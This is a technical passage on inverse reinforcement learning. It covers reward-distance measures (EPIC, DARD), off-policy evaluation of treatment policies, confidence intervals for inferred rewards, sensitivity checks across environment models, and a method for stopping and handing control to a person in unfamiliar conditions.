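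An analyst who plans to use the reward in a new environment would learn the most from a trial that changes the dynamics. If a trial is impractical, records from before and after a past change can replace it, as long as the analyst infers the reward only from the earlier records and writes down the predictions before looking at the later ones.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In simulation, researchers often train a policy on the inferred reward and score it on the true one. A poor score may come from either the inferred reward or the training. Comparing the two rewards directly avoids this ambiguity, but the comparison must ignore differences that do not affect behaviour.

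Besides the STARC distance, researchers use EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, describe its two stages. The first replaces each reward with

r(s, a, s′) + average of [β r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − β r(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from the records. The terms in brackets cancel any potential shaping. The second stage calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

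Drawing the states independently creates impossible transitions, such as a household robot crossing a room in an instant. A reward learned from real movements may assign any value to these transitions, and the arbitrary values can dominate the computed distance. Wulfe and colleagues therefore propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws each next state from an environment model. One term still combines states that might not follow each other, but these transitions are much closer to possible ones. In simulations of navigation and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of the resulting policies better than EPIC.

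This improvement makes DARD depend on the environment model. EPIC includes impossible transitions partly because they might become possible under different dynamics. DARD lacks that protection, so it suits environments whose dynamics will stay much the same.

Both distances also need a second reward for comparison. Researchers who have the true reward can use either distance to measure an inference method's accuracy, so these measures are used mainly in simulation. A hospital does not have the true reward. It could measure the distance between two inferred rewards, but a short distance might mean only that both contain the same mistake.

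### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Yu and Huang used off-policy evaluation to estimate deaths under an untried sepsis treatment policy. One version of the method, importance sampling, weights each recorded history by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the expert's, so histories that the new policy would have made more likely count more.

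Suppose the clinician makes repeated decisions about each patient, treating 88% of the time, and the hospital wants to evaluate a policy of always treating. The estimate can use only the histories in which the clinician treated every time. With ten decisions per patient, 28% of histories qualify. With 50, which is about a day of intensive care in half-hour steps, only one in 600 does. The estimate then depends on a few patients, even though the new policy differs from the clinician's at only 12% of decisions.

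Other methods predict the results of the new policy with a regression or an environment model. They use more of the records, but errors in the model affect the estimate. Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches and can correct for some errors in either part. To estimate the result of an action that nobody tried, all of these methods must assume that it resembles the recorded ones.

Off-policy evaluation can also go wrong when the records omit how sick patients were. In the earlier example, clinicians gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients. The drug lowers the risk of death, but an evaluation without data on severity would favour treating no one. Adding more records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

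When off-policy evaluation scores a policy with the inferred reward, a high score shows only that the policy does well by that reward, not that the reward is correct. Analysts should also estimate the policy's effect on outcomes such as survival, which can be measured without the inferred reward.

### Confidence intervals for inferred rewards

An inferred reward contains sampling error, which carries over into any number calculated from it. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows how to put confidence intervals around such numbers without assuming a simple formula for the reward.

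The logarithm of the expert's policy can stand in for the reward. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so it gives the correct differences between policies. In the clinic example, treating all patients instead of 88% of them raises the average reward per patient by 0.12 × (log 0.88 − log 0.12), or about 0.24. The true reward gives the same answer, because the additional 12% of patients treated gain 2 each.

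1. Estimate the expert's policy with any suitable machine-learning method, and take its logarithm.
2. Estimate the long-run value of the policy of interest under this stand-in reward.
3. Use separate records to estimate how errors in the fitted policy and transitions affect the answer, and subtract that bias.
4. Calculate the interval from how much the contributions of different recorded histories vary.

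In simulations with 10,000 histories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an expert who adapts to a restricted set of actions. The 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time for the fixed policy and 94% of the time for the adapting expert. With 2,500 histories, the rate for the adapting expert was 90%.

Van der Laan and colleagues also applied the method to 731 episodes of illness among employed Americans in 1987. Each day, a person decides whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With a discount factor of 0.90, the method predicts that preventing everyone from seeing a doctor in the first three days would reduce discounted visits by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.198 to 0.251.

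The same calculation implies that the restriction would increase people's total reward by 0.38, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.46. This does not show that people would be better off, because the total leaves out the random terms in the soft-optimal rule, which may represent good reasons that the records omit. In the clinic, forbidding the clinician to wait raises the total by 0.24 if we ignore these terms, but lowers it by about 0.13 if we count them. The interval does not help us decide whether to count them.

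The intervals account for uncertainty from the limited sample of choices and transitions, but not for the possibility that the expert departs from the soft-optimal rule, holds false beliefs, uses a different discount factor or responds to something the records omit. The method also requires the expert to take every action with some minimum probability.

Van der Laan and colleagues point out another limit, which is that observed behaviour generally does not determine how policies compare under new transition probabilities. An analyst who applied the stand-in reward to the clinic's weaker drug could therefore report a very narrow interval around the wrong treatment rate.

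### Re-inferring the reward under several models

In the illness study, the inferred reward also depended heavily on the assumed discount factor, which the interval did not account for. Relative to working without seeing a doctor, the inferred reward for staying at home without seeing one was 0.18 at a discount factor of 0.90, 0.46 at 0.95 and 0.86 at 0.99. The interval at 0.90 ended at 0.43, so it excluded the estimate at 0.99. But the predicted fall in visits stayed between 0.225 and 0.232. It is therefore much safer to use this prediction than to treat the inferred reward as a measure of what people want.

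An analyst can run this kind of check on the environment model.

1. List the models that a well-informed critic could defend. They might differ in how they adjust for severity, how finely they divide the states, or what they assume the expert believes.
2. Infer the reward again under each model, keeping its form and normalisation the same.
3. Compare the weights, after multiplying each by the change that a typical action causes.
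4. Find the recommended actions under each reward, using the environment model that belongs with it. If there is separate evidence about the new environment, use that evidence in every case.
5. For each recommendation that changes, find the point at which it changes and the loss from choosing wrongly.

Varying only the model used for planning is not a substitute for step 2. Suppose the hospital wants to extend the original drug to patients with a milder illness, who are not in the records and benefit half as much. The burden is the same for them, and the clinician's choices for the original patients still imply a gap of 2.

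| Modelled benefit for original patients | Re-inferred burden | Advantage of treating mild patients | Advantage if the burden stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If the burden is held fixed, modelling the drug as more effective makes treating mild patients look better. Re-inferring the burden reverses this, because a clinician who leaves 12% of patients untreated despite a very effective drug must find treatment burdensome. The recommendation for mild patients changes at a modelled benefit of 0.4, but the original patients should get the drug under all three models.

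Todd and Wolpin trace the general idea of checking alternative assumptions to the economist Edward Leamer in 1983, and note that it can take a lot of computation. Such a check also covers only the models on the list. If every model omits the same sign of severity, they may all lead to the same wrong treatment. People who know the setting can help by inspecting the rewards and suggesting what the models omit.

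### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

Some conditions will arise that nobody thought to test. Engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the reward controls, as DriveIRL's safety filter does, or by making the system stop and hand control to a person.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop. The method copies an expert and does not infer a reward, but the same question arises for a planner that uses an inferred reward. The learner has the expert's states and actions from a training environment, but only the expert's states from the new environment. For example, a carmaker might have dashcam footage from another city but no record of the drivers' steering.

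1. Find all the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action, and choose one to follow.
2. Choose a small group of the others as "validators". Use the states from the new environment to select a group that would usually object before the chosen policy departs from what the expert might have done.
3. Follow the chosen policy as long as every validator would take the same action.
4. Stop at the first disagreement.

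If several policies fit all the demonstrations but disagree about what to do now, the demonstrations do not determine the answer, so the system stops. Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the system rarely stops in the training environment and, in the new one, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. A version for experts who choose at random adds up small disagreements over time and stops when the total is too large.

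The guarantee can require a lot of data. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, its simplest formula requires about 2.1 million recorded trajectories from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the relative loss below 10%. Many practical problems may need far fewer, because the formula covers the worst case.

The measure of loss also leaves out everything that happens after the system stops. A policy that stops immediately has no loss in the new environment, although it is useless there. The guarantee on the stopping rate covers only the training environment, so the system may stop often in the new one. It may be sensible for a car to pull over in a blizzard, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and a patient halfway through treatment still needs someone to decide what to do next.

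Designers therefore need to estimate how much a handover reduces the reward. If calling a clinician reduces it by 0.1 and a wrong treatment reduces it by 0.5, the system should hand over only when its treatment has a more than 20% chance of being wrong. This assumes the clinician is available and will decide correctly.

The method may also fail to detect a change in dynamics if the states still look familiar. When the hospital switches to the weaker drug, arriving patients look the same as before, so the validators may agree on treatments that the clinician would no longer choose. Goel and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who behave differently in the two environments, but these weaken as the difference grows.

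Comparing the environment model's predictions with actual outcomes would catch this case. The model predicts that 70% of treated patients will recover. If only 50% do, the gap would usually be clear after about 50 treated patients. The hospital could then suspend the recommendations and measure the new drug's effect, but those first patients would already have received treatment based on the wrong model.
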